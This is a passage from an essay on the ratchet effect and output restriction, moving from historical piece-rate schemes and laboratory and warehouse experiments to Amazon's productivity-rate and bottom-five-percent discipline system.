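Roy's diary supports some of this. One operator told Roy he liked jobs he could throw himself into. McCann sped up on the hinge bases partly because loafing all evening was driving him crazy. But Burawoy's operators also kept their output below a ceiling, which the game alone doesn't explain. Fear of a rate cut does explain it, even if cuts had become rare, because operators who keep to a ceiling give management few high scores that could prompt a cut.

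### The premium plan

The premium plan, which Henry Towne originated and Frederick Halsey made practical in 1891, was meant to make it inexpensive for employers to keep a promise not to cut rates. The employer used the quickest recorded time for a job as the standard. A worker who beat it received his usual hourly wage plus a fraction of the wages saved, typically a third.

Suppose a man earns 20 cents an hour and the standard time for a job is four hours, so the job costs the employer 80 cents. If he finishes it in one hour, an ordinary piece rate would still pay him 80 cents, four times his usual wage, and the employer would be tempted to cut the rate. Under the premium plan he gets 20 cents for the hour plus a third of the 60 cents saved, for a total of 40 cents, which doubles his hourly pay and halves the employer's cost. Taylor called the plan a great invention and reported that soldiering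 (deliberately working slowly) declined after a year or two without rate cuts.

But the standard still came from the workers' own past speed. Taylor imagined two men, Smart and Honest, who each receive a new job that can be done in an hour. Smart takes four hours at first and Honest takes one and a half. When both later do the job in one hour, Smart earns 40 cents and Honest about 23. Taylor expected most of the shop to copy Smart. The plan weakened the motive to hold back on old jobs, but he thought it made soldiering on new ones worse than under ordinary piecework.

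### The Lancashire cotton lists

In the cotton mills of Lancashire, in northern England, the promise covered whole districts. Huberman's *When Piece Rates Work* (1995) describes printed price lists that unions and employers negotiated for spinning yarn on mules, machines with hundreds of spindles. By the 1890s, the lists of two towns, Bolton for fine yarn and Oldham for coarse, set the pay of about three-quarters of the region's cotton spinners.

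Piece-rate lists fixed in advance how spinners and employers would share the gains from a better machine. Under the Manchester list of 1829, which followed Bolton's, spinners earned 7½ pence a pound for one grade of yarn on a mule with 300 spindles and 6¼ pence on one with 468. If output rose in proportion to the spindles, the spinner on the larger mule earned 30 percent more while the employer paid 17 percent less per pound. Bolton's list made no deduction for speed, so a spinner whose mule ran faster kept the whole gain. Oldham's list set the rate by dividing a standard weekly wage by the normal output of each type of mule. Later versions added a speed clause that split the gains from faster running between spinner and employer.

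Spinners seem to have worked harder under the lists. In Oldham their pay rose by 32 percent between 1870 and 1900, after correcting for shorter hours. Huberman attributes about 5 points of that to higher list prices, 15 to the spinners' share of productivity gains, and 12 to greater effort. The last figure is what was left after subtracting the other two, so it includes any error in them. But a comparison with earlier decades supports the same conclusion. Between 1830 and 1850, before most of the lists, productivity grew by about 2 percent a year while earnings stayed flat.

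Workers could believe in the lists for several reasons. Skilled male spinners were hard to replace, and long strikes had shown employers that breaking an agreement could be expensive. Local newspapers named the firms that did so, and one report in the 1840s described a Bolton firm as having cut rates for 35 years. Most important, honest employers had reason to punish a cheat, who could undercut them. In the mid-1890s a mill in the coarse-spinning town of Darwen began making fine yarn at Oldham prices, which were lower than Bolton's for fine yarn. Its workers objected, most other mill employers in the area sided with them, and the mill went back to coarse yarn.

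Under the lists, employers could also cut all prices by 5 percent in bad times and restore them when trade recovered. An 1893 agreement limited them to one such change a year. A spinner could tell such a cut from a penalty for working fast because it applied to everyone.

Mills in Fall River, Massachusetts, used the same kind of machines and employed many spinners from Lancashire, but their lists never became established and rate cutting continued. Huberman attributes this to workers moving around more and owners changing technology faster, which made a reputation of little use to either side. Lancashire's stable lists applied to mules, and kept them competitive for longer than was good for an industry that was slow to adopt the newer technology of ring spinning.

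### Lincoln Electric and the problem of competitors

Lincoln Electric, a maker of welding equipment in Cleveland, Ohio, paid piece rates for most of the twentieth century and promised to change a rate only when the method of work changed. That exception left a lot of room for rate cuts. Starkey had warned Roy that the methods department could change a drill size or alter the set-up a little and then cut the price, and Western Electric's engineers redesigned jobs that paid too well. The wording of Lincoln's promise alone would not have reassured the workers in Roy's shop or at Western Electric.

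Workers could judge whether to trust the promise by how Lincoln treated them in other ways. The company paid large yearly bonuses out of profits, its managers met regularly with an elected employee board, and from 1958 it guaranteed work to long-serving staff. If it had disguised a rate cut as a new method, it would have saved a little money on one job but risked losing the workers' cooperation.

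Few firms managed anything similar, which *Worker Cooperation and the Ratchet Effect* (Carmichael and Macleod, 2000) attributes to competition. In its model, competition makes rate cuts inevitable, and workers respond by restricting output and keeping good ideas to themselves. The paper treats Lincoln and the English cotton spinners as exceptions that depended on some shelter from competition. Huberman describes an honest firm that keeps the old price after its workers find a faster way to do a job, so their earnings rise. Then a rival, perhaps founded by a former employee, teaches the same method to new workers at a lower price, and the first firm must cut its rate or lose its customers.

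Charness and colleagues found that competition protects workers, but this works only when a worker is hiding her own ability. If she is hiding a trick that anyone can learn, rival employers can use it without hiring her. Workers in a machine shop hide both kinds of knowledge, so competition between employers could help a gifted driller but hurt one who had worked out a better drill speed.

### Rate cuts, layoffs or loyalty

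Fear of rate cuts explains the ceiling on reported earnings in Roy's shop better than any other explanation. Jobs that could have paid $1.50 and jobs that could have paid $2.50 all ended up at about $1.25, so the men were limiting the figure that management would see, regardless of the effort each job took. Turret lathe operators, whose guaranteed wage was 5 cents higher, could safely turn in $1.35. The same fear explains why the men worked slowly during time studies. It doesn't explain why they also took their time repairing faulty parts, work that had no piece rate and no prospect of one.

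Fear of layoffs isn't necessary for workers to restrict output, since Roy's workmates did so in a wartime plant that was short of labour. They restricted it just as firmly as workers had in 1931, when Mathewson published his book and the Hawthorne observations began. Layoffs were a serious worry then because orders were disappearing, and a group that finished its work quickly might lose its jobs. Fear of layoffs also doesn't explain why workers treated $1.29 as acceptable but not $1.30.

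Group loyalty is harder to separate from fear of cuts, because it often served to prevent them. Joe Mucha, who ran Roy's machine on the day shift, worked on the same jobs at the same prices, so a cut that Roy provoked would have cost Mucha money too. He checked Roy's totals and warned him when they climbed too high. But the men at Hawthorne had seen no rate cuts of their own and still punished fast workers, which suggests that a group can keep up a norm without a recent cut to justify it.

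Roy thought that talk on the shop floor could never settle whether fear of rate cuts led the men to restrict output. Someone would have to change working conditions so that the men had much less reason to fear a cut, and then see whether they produced more, but nobody in his shop tried this.

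## Laboratory tests of output restriction

The test Roy wanted requires knowing how much people would produce if working fast could never leave them worse off. No factory records this. The driller's time sheet shows only the pieces he turned in, and he has good reason to hide how many he could have made. Roy was the driller, and even he could only estimate the difference.

Some researchers have looked for indirect signs of restriction instead. Cardella and Depew (2016), in *Testing for the Ratchet Effect*, describe two such studies. One, of farm contracts between landowners and tenants, found little sign of a ratchet effect. The other, of schools where teachers earned bonuses if pupils beat a target, found drops in pupils' results consistent with teachers holding back to keep later targets low. But such patterns are easy to misread. If a salesperson has a lucky quarter, her target rises and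 her sales then fall back to normal, which can look like restriction even if she tried equally hard throughout. Matejka, Mahlendorf and Schäffer (2020), in *The Ratchet Effect*, used a model of target setting to show that the tests in earlier research can detect a ratchet effect where none exists.

In a laboratory, the experimenter can assign each participant an ability and see whether they use all of it. Alternatively, the experimenter can give everyone the same real task, ensure that one group won't be penalized for working fast, and use that group's output to estimate what the others could do.

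### Chinese managers in a planning game

In *Gaming against managers in incentive systems*, Cooper, Kagel and colleagues (1999) ran a production-planning experiment in China with students and with textile-industry managers who knew this kind of planning from their jobs. One participant played a firm, which the experimenters assigned either high or low productivity. The firm knew its productivity and chose how much to produce. Another participant played the planner, who saw the output but not the productivity and then gave the firm an easy or a tough contract. A productive firm could produce the amount that suited it best and reveal that it was productive, or copy the output of an unproductive firm. Economists call the copying "pooling", because the planner then can't tell the two types apart.

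Fréchette (2014) reviews the results in *Experimental Economics Across Subject Populations*. There were ten sessions with students and twelve with managers. Each had 36 games, and participants swapped roles after every six. From the start, planners gave easier contracts to firms with low output, but most people playing firms at first chose the output that would have been best if the planner's reaction didn't matter. With experience, more of the productive firms cut their output to the second-lowest level, but a sizeable share were still ignoring the planner's reaction in the last 12 games.

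Higher stakes helped students learn sooner that holding back output paid off. Some students played for five times the standard stakes. At those stakes, pooling at the second-lowest level was worth 150 yuan, at a time when an associate professor earned 1,200 yuan a month. They held back more than the other students in the early games, but the difference had disappeared by the end.

The managers, who all played for the higher stakes, behaved much like the students when the instructions used neutral terms. When the instructions referred to planners, firms and contracts, managers playing firms held back more in the later games, and managers playing planners reacted more strongly to a firm's output. This wording hardly changed how students played firms. So the managers' experience helped them mainly when the game resembled their work, and an abstract experiment may understate how well people play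 the same game in their own jobs.

The laboratory setting may also partly explain the slow learning, because each participant had to work out the planner's reaction alone. Roy, by contrast, learned the highest safe figure from Jack Starkey before starting on the machine.

An earlier experiment, run by Chaudhuri in 1998, found almost no restriction. Most of the productive participants showed what they could do. Cardella and Depew point out that the participants playing employers seldom raised the quota after seeing high output, so workers had little reason to hide it. The result is therefore no evidence against the ratchet effect, which depends on employers raising quotas in response to high output.

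### Competition for workers and for jobs

Charness and colleagues used a similar two-period game with an employer in place of the planner. A worker of high or low ability chose high or low output, and the firm then decided whether to charge a high or low fee for the right to work, much as a taxi owner charges a driver who keeps the fares. A worker who produced a lot in the first period could expect the high fee in the second. Without competition, a substantial number of high-ability workers chose low output in the first period to avoid that fee. When the experimenters introduced competition, the effect nearly disappeared.

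The experiment tested competition among workers as well as among firms. If workers compete for jobs, an able worker who hides her ability risks looking like a poor hire and losing her job.

The risk of looking like a poor hire didn't stop workers from restricting output in the workplaces Mathewson described in 1931, even though many other people would have wanted their jobs. Those workers could slow down together, and a man who produced as much as everyone around him didn't look like a poor hire. Able workers in the experiment had no workmates to coordinate with. Participants also did no actual work. They chose their output from two options, so the game couldn't show whether people who hold back also fail to improve.

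### Envelopes at twenty cents each

The experiment in Cardella and Depew's *Output restriction and the ratchet effect* (2018) used real work. At Texas Tech University, 229 people, mostly of student age, stuffed fund-raising letters for the alumni association into envelopes. They sat behind screens and worked for two ten-minute periods, with a break of about ten minutes in between. In the first period, everyone earned 20 cents an envelope.

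One group knew that its rate would stay at 20 cents an envelope. Its members filled an average of 34.6 envelopes in the first period, with individual totals from 17 to 54. A second group knew that anyone who filled more than 29 in the first period would get only 10 cents an envelope in the second. About three-quarters of the first group filled more than 29, so the rule should have affected most of the second group.

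It also meant that people could earn more by restricting their output. Someone who could fill 35 envelopes in the first period and 45 in the next would earn $11.50 by working at full speed and $14.80 by stopping at 29 in the first period. Even someone as fast as the best performers in the first group, at 54 envelopes and then 63, would earn $17.10 at full speed and $18.40 by holding back.

In the two remaining conditions, people worked in groups of seven, and everyone's rate fell if four or more members went over 29. Some of these groups first had three minutes to talk face to face, with the experimenter out of the room.

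| What could cause a rate cut | People | Average envelopes, first period | Share filling 29 or fewer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 42 | 34.6 | 24% |
| Own output | 45 | 29.4 | 71% |
| Group's output, no talking | 42 | 33.5 | 29% |
| Group's output, after talking | 49 | 31.7 | 53% |

People produced 15 percent less when the cut depended on their own output, and they did so in the first ten minutes, without practice. Seven of the 45 stopped at 29. Nine stopped at 28, and Cardella and Depew suspect that some of them did so in case they had misread the rule. The contrast with the slow learners in China probably comes from the instructions, which gave the exact output that would trigger the cut.

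Workers still restricted their output less than predicted. A worker who cared only about money and effort would never have gone over 29, but 29 percent of participants did. If the two groups were equally able, roughly six in ten of those who could have beaten 29 held back. Those who went over 29 may have lost count or enjoyed working fast. Some may have wanted to help their university, which would make restriction weaker here than in a job where they didn't care about the letters.

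### Why talking brought restriction back

The group result fits the model better. Under the rule for groups of seven, one person's restraint made a difference only if exactly three of the other six went over 29. If those six were as fast as the people with a fixed rate, the chance of that was about 12 percent. A person who could fill 35 envelopes and then 45 would give up $1.20 for certain in return for a 12 percent chance of saving $4.50, an expected saving of 54 cents. Most people worked at roughly full speed. On average, people in the groups filled about one envelope fewer than those with a fixed rate. That difference could easily be chance, though a sample of 42 could also miss a small effect.

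Restriction returned after participants talked for three minutes. More than a third of them filled 28 or 29 envelopes, compared with one person in the fixed-rate group. The fall in average output is less certain. People in the same group had influenced one another, so the safest comparison is between whole sessions, and on that comparison the fall was only borderline significant.

Cardella and Depew argue that talking left the financial incentives unchanged, since the agreements weren't binding and nobody could see who broke them. But talking could still help people predict what the others would do, which mattered under this rule. If exactly four of the seven stay at 29 or below, any one of those four who sped up would trigger the cut and lose money, so their agreement can hold without threats. Such an agreement would be harder to sustain under a target based on average output, like the one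 for 20 workers in the economic model, because each worker there gains by working faster, whatever the others do. Cardella and Depew accept that their rule probably made it easier for groups to hold back together.

The screens, by contrast, made it harder to enforce an agreement to restrict output. The wiremen at Hawthorne knew who was working too fast and could hit him on the arm, while a student who promised to stop at 29 could fill 50 and leave without anyone finding out. A crew that works side by side for years may therefore restrict output more successfully than these groups did, even under a less convenient rule.

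Cardella and Depew recommend that firms judge output by the group where they can, especially if workers are far apart or rarely talk. Their results support this as a way to get more envelopes filled. It doesn't protect workers from the rate cut, because working fast is what brings it about.

### The cost of missed practice

Restriction in the first period also seems to have made people slower in the second. People paid a fixed rate filled about 45 envelopes in the second period, ten more than in the first. Many had found better methods, such as rearranging the materials or stuffing a whole stack before sealing any of it. People whose own output could have led to a rate cut averaged 39.8, although most of them had kept the full rate and no longer had any reason to hold back.

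Some of these participants were earning only 10 cents an envelope by the second period, which could have discouraged them. To check this, the experimenters recruited another 51 people and cut everyone's rate to 10 cents in the second period, regardless of their output in the first. These people still filled an average of 43.6 envelopes. Cardella and Depew conclude that missed practice reduced output by at least 9 percent. In another envelope-stuffing experiment, by DellaVigna and colleagues, the same pay cut reduced output by more, about 12 percent. Even an effect that large would explain only about a third of the gap in Cardella and Depew's experiment, because fewer than three in ten people had their rate cut. Their experiment can't rule out that some people had settled into a slower pace.

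If output is lost because workers missed practice, ending the ratchet won't immediately restore it. Measuring workers again at that point would also mislead the employer, since even those trying their hardest would be slower than if they had never held back.

### Moving workers between jobs

A newer experiment, *Can job rotation eliminate the Ratchet effect* (Wei, 2020), tests job rotation rather than competition as a remedy. Some workers knew they would later move to a different job, so their current output had less influence on the terms they would face there. This reduced the ratchet effect. Wei's dissertation, *Essays in Managerial Economics*, reports that the effect also shrank when the employer could choose to rotate workers at a cost.

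Rotating workers between jobs should work best if high output reveals that a job is easy, because someone else then faces the tougher standard. If high output reveals that a worker is able, a manager can use that knowledge to set the standard in the worker's next job. Rotation may also work less well where workers know and like their successors, because leaving them a tougher standard could feel like a betrayal.

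### Firing, fatigue and friendships

None of these participants could be fired. The slowest person in the fixed-rate group filled 17 envelopes and lost only the pay for the ones left unfilled. A worker with a quota has to produce enough to meet it but not so much that it triggers a rate cut, and when those two levels are close, the worker may have no room to restrict output. An experiment without the threat of dismissal is therefore likely to overstate how much workers in insecure jobs hold back.

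Fatigue probably works in the other direction. Almost anyone can stuff envelopes at top speed for ten minutes, but Roy couldn't always keep up his test speed over a full shift. Holding back is more attractive in a tiring job because it brings physical relief as well as a lower target. Fatigue also makes the motive harder to identify, because a tired worker and a strategic one can produce the same number of pieces. Short sessions can't reveal injuries or exhaustion, so they provide no evidence on how a rising standard affects health.

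The use of students seems a smaller problem. Fréchette compared students with professionals across 13 experiments, including the one in China, and in nine of them the two groups responded similarly to the incentives. Where they differed, the professionals were often reacting to something in their working lives that the laboratory had left out. One such thing is friendship, since a participant who triggers a cut for six strangers does not have to face them afterwards.

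Bellemare and Shearer ran the closest equivalent to these experiments in a real job, at a tree-planting firm. They offered workers the chance of a higher piece rate if they planted few enough trees in a trial period, and the workers planted fewer than in a comparison period. The planters were doing their usual work for their usual employer, which answers some of the doubts about experiments that use students and envelope tasks. But they too knew in advance that working slowly could raise their pay. Many employers never explain how today's output will affect tomorrow's target, and the warehouse trial with new pickers tested whether workers figure this out themselves.

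## A warehouse trial in which targets followed each worker's speed

Abeler and colleagues studied new pickers whose firm told them how it would set their next target. The firm left them to work out that scanning quickly now would make the bonus harder to earn a few weeks later, and hardly any of them slowed down.

### The site and its bonus

About 900 people worked in the warehouse each day. Most had only a high-school education, and their average age was 33. They worked individually, with containers queuing at every station, so a slow picker didn't hold up anyone else and the scan records measured each person's own output.

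The warehouse had 75 areas, each with its own target rate. The firm converted scans into standard hours, each equal to an hour's work at the target rate. In an area with a target of 200 scans an hour, 400 scans count as two standard hours, however long they take.

A worker earned no bonus for her first 26 standard hours in a week. Her bonus then grew steadily until she reached 44 standard hours, after which it stayed the same. The average bonus was about 10 percent of weekly pay, and the maximum was about 38 percent. In the trial with new hires, 93 percent of weekly totals fell between 26 and 44 standard hours, so extra scans nearly always earned extra money.

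Workers responded strongly to this bonus when their targets were fixed. The firm had paid only an hourly wage until December 2014, when it began phasing in the bonus. Output rose by 12.5 percent compared with another of the firm's warehouses, where the pay scheme stayed the same. The firm didn't choose at random which site got the bonus, but output at the two sites had moved in parallel beforehand. Pay rose by about 10 percent, so the labour cost of each item barely changed. The firm was still pleased, because it could get more work out of the same machines.

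### New hires with individual targets

For 40 weeks, the researchers randomly split each week's new hires into two groups. In week three, the firm told one group that their own speed in weeks four to six would count for half of their targets in weeks seven to nine. The other group knew that their own speed in those weeks would not affect their targets. Both groups had the same targets in weeks four to six, so any difference in speed should reflect what workers expected to happen later.

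Of the 1,294 people who reached week four, 631 were in the group with individual targets. They scanned 0.1 percent less per hour than the others (95 percent confidence interval: 1.2 percent less to 1.0 percent more). Some may have needed time to notice the incentive, and some may have planned to leave before they could benefit from a lower target. But among people who stayed through week nine, the difference in week six was still only 0.5 percent and could easily have been due to chance.

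### How much slowing down would have paid

This result would be unsurprising if the new hires had little to gain by holding back. Under the firm's bonus formula, an average worker who slowed down slightly in weeks four to six would have lost money overall, recovering only about 45 cents in weeks seven to nine for each dollar of bonus she gave up. Unlike the envelope stuffers, she would have benefited from slowing down only if she valued the easier pace more than the lost money.

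Abeler and colleagues used workers' response to the original bonus to estimate how much workers valued that rest. Workers similar to the new hires had increased their output by 10.5 percent when the bonus came in. The individual targets cancelled nearly half of the reward for an extra scan, so they should have undone about half of that increase. Abeler and colleagues predicted a fall of at least 5.5 percent in their 2023 working paper and at least 5 percent in the version published in the *American Economic Review* in 2025. The main results of both warehouse trials are the same in the two versions.

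Their model also allows for much larger falls. With the values they consider most realistic, a fully informed worker would have slowed down by about 70 percent, doing only nine or ten standard hours a week for three weeks and giving up her bonus. Her next target would have been so low that she could earn the maximum bonus for the following three weeks without working harder than usual.

It's hard to believe that someone in her second month at a job would try this, even if she understood the rule perfectly. The published appendix includes a more plausible calculation that assumes workers, for fear of attracting attention, would never slow down by more than 20 percent. The predicted fall is then about 3 percent at the realistic values and never less than 2.3 percent. That is still a larger fall than any within the trial's confidence interval, but the gap between prediction and behaviour is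 smaller than it is with the headline figure.

The model also leaves out learning. The firm normally raised new hires' targets as they gained experience, because it expected them to get faster. A picker who held back in her second month might have missed useful practice, as the envelope stuffers seem to have done. That risk would have given her another reason to keep up her speed.

### Ten months of shared targets

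An earlier trial at the same warehouse gave workers more time to notice a ratchet. It began in June 2015 and eventually included 1,447 people. The researchers randomly chose 573 of them as rate setters. Every four weeks, the firm set the target in each area to the rate setters' average speed there over the previous four weeks. The new target applied to everyone, but the other 874 workers knew their own speed did not affect it.

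Over ten of these four-week periods, rate setters were 1.0 percent slower than the others, with a confidence interval from 2.1 percent slower to 0.2 percent faster. The gap seemed to widen slightly over time, but that could have been chance.

The rate setters slowed down by about 2 percent where the equivalent of about five people determined a target, and by 0.8 percent where about 40 did. This suggests that some rate setters understood the incentive.

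The trial could have missed a slowdown that both groups shared. A rate setter's colleagues also benefited if she worked slowly, so if the workers had agreed on a common pace, the two groups would have worked at similar speeds. This could also have happened if the other workers didn't believe the firm's promise to ignore their speed. Abeler and colleagues think such distrust is unlikely because the firm made the promise explicitly and kept it. When the trial ended, the firm began setting targets from everyone's average speed, as it already did at its other warehouse.

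Fear of dismissal could also have kept people working fast. The firm's policy was to offer extra training to anyone who stayed more than 30 percent below the average speed for a long time. It dismissed only about 0.2 percent of workers a month, mostly over attendance or misconduct. But new hires may not have known this.

### The online tests

To remove the fear of dismissal, the researchers ran an online experiment with 430 of the warehouse's workers after the group trial. Participants clicked a button as often as they could in 90-second periods. They knew that outside researchers were running the study and that the firm wouldn't see their individual results.

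In the complex version, the bonus worked much as it did in the warehouse. The target was 300 clicks in the first period, and in the second it was the average of the participant's first-period clicks and a random number close to 300. In the simple version, the target stayed at 300, but the researchers subtracted a participant's first-period earnings from her second-period earnings. Everyone then played both periods again.

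People in the complex version averaged 441 clicks in the periods when speed would raise their next target, which was statistically indistinguishable from the average for people whose target never changed. In the simple version the average was 338, close to the 347 clicks people made when they weren't paid for clicking. Many participants in the simple version stopped clicking almost entirely, while others continued at about 450.

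Afterwards, the researchers asked workers how someone could earn the most money over the last two periods. A typical answer in the complex version was "Click fast!" In their answers, 19 percent of workers in that version recognized a reason to click less at first, compared with 44 percent in the simple version.

That advice was reasonable. Someone who clicked 460 times in each period of the complex version would earn about $3.18, but only $2.92 if she slowed to 300 clicks in the first period. She could do better only with a drastic slowdown, such as not clicking at all in the first period, which would earn her the maximum of $3.63 in the second. In the simple version, clicks in the first period never added to her total, so she could slow down by any amount without losing money. The two versions therefore differed both in how much a modest slowdown cost and in how easy the future cost was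 to see.

Further tests on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks, changed the simple version into the complex one step by step.

| How fast work affected later pay | Average clicks when speed had a future cost | Share who mentioned that cost |
|---|---|---|
| First-period earnings subtracted from later pay | 211 | 80% |
| The same, with a random element in the target | 247 | 71% |
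| Higher later target, with the effect on pay spelled out | 362 | 58% |
| Higher later target, with the effect stated in standard minutes | 425 | 40% |

Each step made people respond less to the future cost, and replacing the subtraction with a moving target had the largest effect on clicks. According to the model, people facing a moving target would have done best not to click at all in the first period. Had they fully understood their incentives, they would have clicked less than people in the simple version, but they clicked far more. This supports the idea that complexity hid the future cost, although someone who considered only modest slowdowns would also have kept clicking.

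Difficult wording wasn't the cause. The instructions for the complex version were slightly easier to read than those for the simple one, and about as easy as the firm's own explanations to its staff.

### Who noticed the future cost

The warehouse workers also took the Cognitive Reflection Test, which measures whether people stop to check their first thought. Each of its three questions has an answer that seems obvious but is wrong. In the complex version, workers who got none or one right showed essentially no response to the prospect of higher future targets, while those who got two or three right slowed down somewhat. Higher scorers were also more likely to mention the effect on future targets when asked about the best strategy.

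The Mechanical Turk workers averaged about 2 correct answers, compared with 0.6 for the warehouse workers, which may partly explain why they noticed the cost more often. But low scores are common. Abeler and colleagues cite representative surveys in which 64 percent of people got at most one answer right.

The evidence linking test scores to slowing down in the complex version is weaker than the evidence that complexity matters. It comes from comparing subgroups, and the researchers hadn't registered their analysis in advance. Neither years of schooling nor scores on a test of reasoning backwards from later consequences predicted who slowed down in that version. The link with the reflection test appeared again among the Mechanical Turk workers, but it was only borderline statistically significant.

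Workers' behaviour online also matched their behaviour in the warehouse. The published analysis covers 79 workers who took part in the group trial and later played the complex version. Being a rate setter reduced warehouse output by about 6 percentage points more among workers who showed more signs of noticing the future cost online than among the rest. The sample is small, but the result suggests that the average effect can be near zero even when a minority of workers hold back.

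### Can a hidden ratchet benefit workers?

Workers work harder when they overlook that speed raises their future targets, and under a given pay scheme this leaves them worse off. Abeler and colleagues estimate the loss at a minimum of about 6 percent of an average weekly bonus. They also calculate that the firm would have had to raise bonuses by at least 30 percent to get the same effort from fully informed workers.

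But if workers understood the ratchet, the firm might offer a different scheme. It might, for instance, raise the initial target so that workers had less bonus to protect by holding back. Workers could then be worse off than if they had never noticed the ratchet and kept the easier target. The claim that a hidden ratchet can benefit both sides is based on this possibility.

The published calculations give this claim limited support. Abeler and colleagues tried 13 values for the strength of workers' motives other than pay. Hiding the ratchet raised profits and the combined gain to firm and workers in every case, but workers gained in only six, all with very strong non-pay motives. At the value closest to what they consider realistic, the firm would lower its initial target by 15 percent if workers knew about the ratchet. Hiding it at that value raised profit by 111 units and left workers 26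 units worse off.

The calculations also treat all of a worker's non-pay motives as enjoyment of the work. If some of her extra effort comes from fear of losing her job, they overstate how much she benefits. They also assume that the firm can't change the hourly wage and that nobody leaves because of the scheme.

Even if workers came out ahead, they would have put in effort they wouldn't have chosen had they fully understood the terms. This objection is stronger if the employer deliberately obscures the terms. In *Complexity and the Ratchet Effect*, a summary of the same project, Abeler, Huffman and Raymond consider whether firms can "strategically introduce complexity" to hide the ratchet. The working paper concludes that only the parts of a contract that reduce effort should be complex.

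The firm in the study doesn't seem to have planned this. Some of its managers apparently hadn't realized that moving targets could give workers a reason to slow down. Once they knew, they had an interest in keeping the incentive hard to see. The firm refused to test a simpler version in the warehouse because it feared that output would fall.

Hiding information from workers can also be expensive when they know the employer is doing it. Ely, Georgiadis and Rayo (2025), in *Feedback Design in Dynamic Moral Hazard*, analyse an employer who keeps a worker uninformed about her progress. She works harder but costs more to motivate. The warehouse firm avoided that cost because most workers didn't notice that they were missing information about the bonus.

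### What this means for transparency rules

Publishing the formula for a target may do little to help workers. The new hires had heard in fairly plain language how the firm would calculate their targets, and almost none of them acted on it. Laws that require employers to disclose quotas may give workers even less information if they cover only the current quota and not how this week's work will change the next one.

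A more useful disclosure would show a worker how her current speed is likely to affect her later pay. For example, a picker could see the bonus she would earn next month at her current speed and at a speed 10 percent lower. The Mechanical Turk results suggest that such information would help, but clearer presentation has a limited effect. In further tests, restating the whole scheme in money and removing the floor and cap on the bonus each had a negligible effect alone. Making both changes led people to slow down, though much less than in the simple version.

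Giving pickers better information could also lead the firm to change the scheme. If many pickers responded by holding back, the firm would lose output and learn less about how fast they could work. It might then raise its targets or return to fixed ones, which would remove the ratchet. A transparency rule alone doesn't determine which the firm would choose.

### What a bonus scheme cannot show

The weak response in the warehouse doesn't mean the ratchet was harmless, because workers who don't restrict their output still face the higher targets that their speed produces. The trials measured scans and pay but not injuries or exhaustion, so they can't show whether the extra effort affected workers' health.

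The setting also made it hard for workers to learn from one another. The new hires were spread across a large site and rarely met others in the trial, and experienced colleagues worked under a different rule, so the new hires had no one like Jack Starkey to warn them. Ten months of gradual changes to a shared target may be too little time for a tradition like the one in Roy's shop to develop, especially where many people leave within their first year.

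Pickers who held back risked only their bonuses, so the trials, like the envelope experiment, provide little evidence about jobs in which slow workers can be dismissed.

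## Amazon's warehouse rates

Amazon employs more than 740,000 people in over 1,000 American warehouses, and its software compares many of them with their colleagues every week. Workers can lose their jobs for being slow but earn nothing extra for being fast.

Much of what outsiders know about this system comes from the Senate HELP Committee's *The "Injury-Productivity Trade-off"* (2024), which followed an 18-month inquiry. The committee's majority staff wrote it under the chairman, Senator Bernie Sanders, who had already blamed Amazon's injuries on "corporate greed" in the letter that opens the committee's *Documents Produced by Amazon*. The staff conducted 135 interviews, and nearly 500 current and former workers volunteered their stories, though injured workers had more reason to come forward than those with no complaints. Amazon gave the committee 285 documents, nearly half of them training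 materials for first-aid staff, and no emails.

In a reply published in December 2024, Amazon called the workers' accounts unverified and pointed out that 135 people are about 0.02 percent of its frontline American staff. Such interviews can't show how common a practice is, but they are better evidence that it exists, since workers also supplied photographs of their screens and of whiteboards showing the rates.

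### Units, seconds and idle minutes

Amazon tracks three figures for people who scan items at a workstation, including their rate, which is the number of units they handle per hour. At many sites, robots carry tall shelves to each station, where one worker stows new stock on them and another picks items customers have ordered. Workers at these sites told the committee what rates Amazon expected of them.

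| Job | Expected units per hour | Seconds per unit at the highest rate |
|---|---|---|
| Stowing | 220 to 350 | 10 |
| Picking | 350 to 450 | 8 |
| Packing orders of several items | Up to 200 | 18 |
| Sealing small packages by machine | 500 to 600 | 6 |

Each range comes from only a handful of people, but a photographed whiteboard confirms the figure of 600 an hour at one site. A worker who kept up that rate would repeat the same movements 5,400 times in a ten-hour shift with an hour of breaks.

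Takt time, a manufacturing term, is the number of seconds between scans. A timer on the worker's screen resets with every scan. One man had to average 13 seconds or less over his shift, and toilet trips and machine faults counted against him. A packer near St. Louis had a card that gave her 37 seconds to fill, seal and label a box, whether it held one item or 20.

Unknown idle time builds up when a worker is logged off or inactive for at least 30 minutes in total without a reason Amazon considers valid. In December 2023, a worker in Washington State explained 48 idle minutes as several trips to the toilet. The warehouse covers about a million square feet, so a single trip can take a long time. The manager excused 14 minutes and issued a written warning for the other 34.

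Amazon has repeatedly said it has no "fixed quotas". In 2020 it told members of Congress it didn't use quotas at all, but the same letter described its "target performance expectations" in detail. The committee called this a word game. Workers knew their numbers, and managers confronted them for falling short.

In its reply, Amazon said its expectations follow what a site's workers achieve each week, with allowance for factors such as the season. It offered this as proof of fairness, arguing that it asks only for what the vast majority have shown they can do. But a standard that follows the team's output can ratchet, unlike a fixed quota.

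### The slowest five percent

Amazon's main disciplinary rule for speed compares each worker every week with others doing the same job at the same site. The slowest five percent may face discipline, and repeated discipline leads to dismissal, although Amazon says this rarely happens. The rule covers entry-level workers at fulfilment centres, where Amazon stores goods and packs orders. It applies once they have worked 160 hours in total, in weeks when they spend at least five hours on the job being compared.

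Suppose 100 people do the same job, each at a different whole-number speed from 201 to 300 units an hour. The five slowest, at 201 to 205, may face discipline. If everyone speeds up by 30 units an hour, the same five people are still the slowest, at 231 to 235. A woman who worked at 220 before the change was faster than 19 of the others. If she stays at 220 while the other 99 speed up, she becomes the slowest of the 100.

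If luck alone determined who landed in the bottom five percent each week, a worker would have a 92 percent chance of landing there at least once in 50 weeks. In practice the same people tend to be slow from week to week, so fewer workers come under threat, but those who do face it more often.

Internal documents from 2020 show that Amazon's system then flagged workers only if they were in the slowest five percent and also worked at no more than half the expected rate. If the expected rate in the example were 250, a worker would have had to fall to 125 to be flagged, and nobody in the group was that slow. The committee couldn't establish whether Amazon still applied this second test. If it does, the claim that five in every hundred workers are always at risk is wrong.

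Workers may feel threatened because many don't know exactly what rate would put them at risk. Some watch their rate on a screen all day, while others learn that they fell behind only when a manager tells them, sometimes weeks later. "There's an existential dread about rate when you don't know what it is," one told the committee. Supervisors at several sites had to speak to the slowest people on every shift, and workers described being told they were in the bottom two percent or 58th out of 60.

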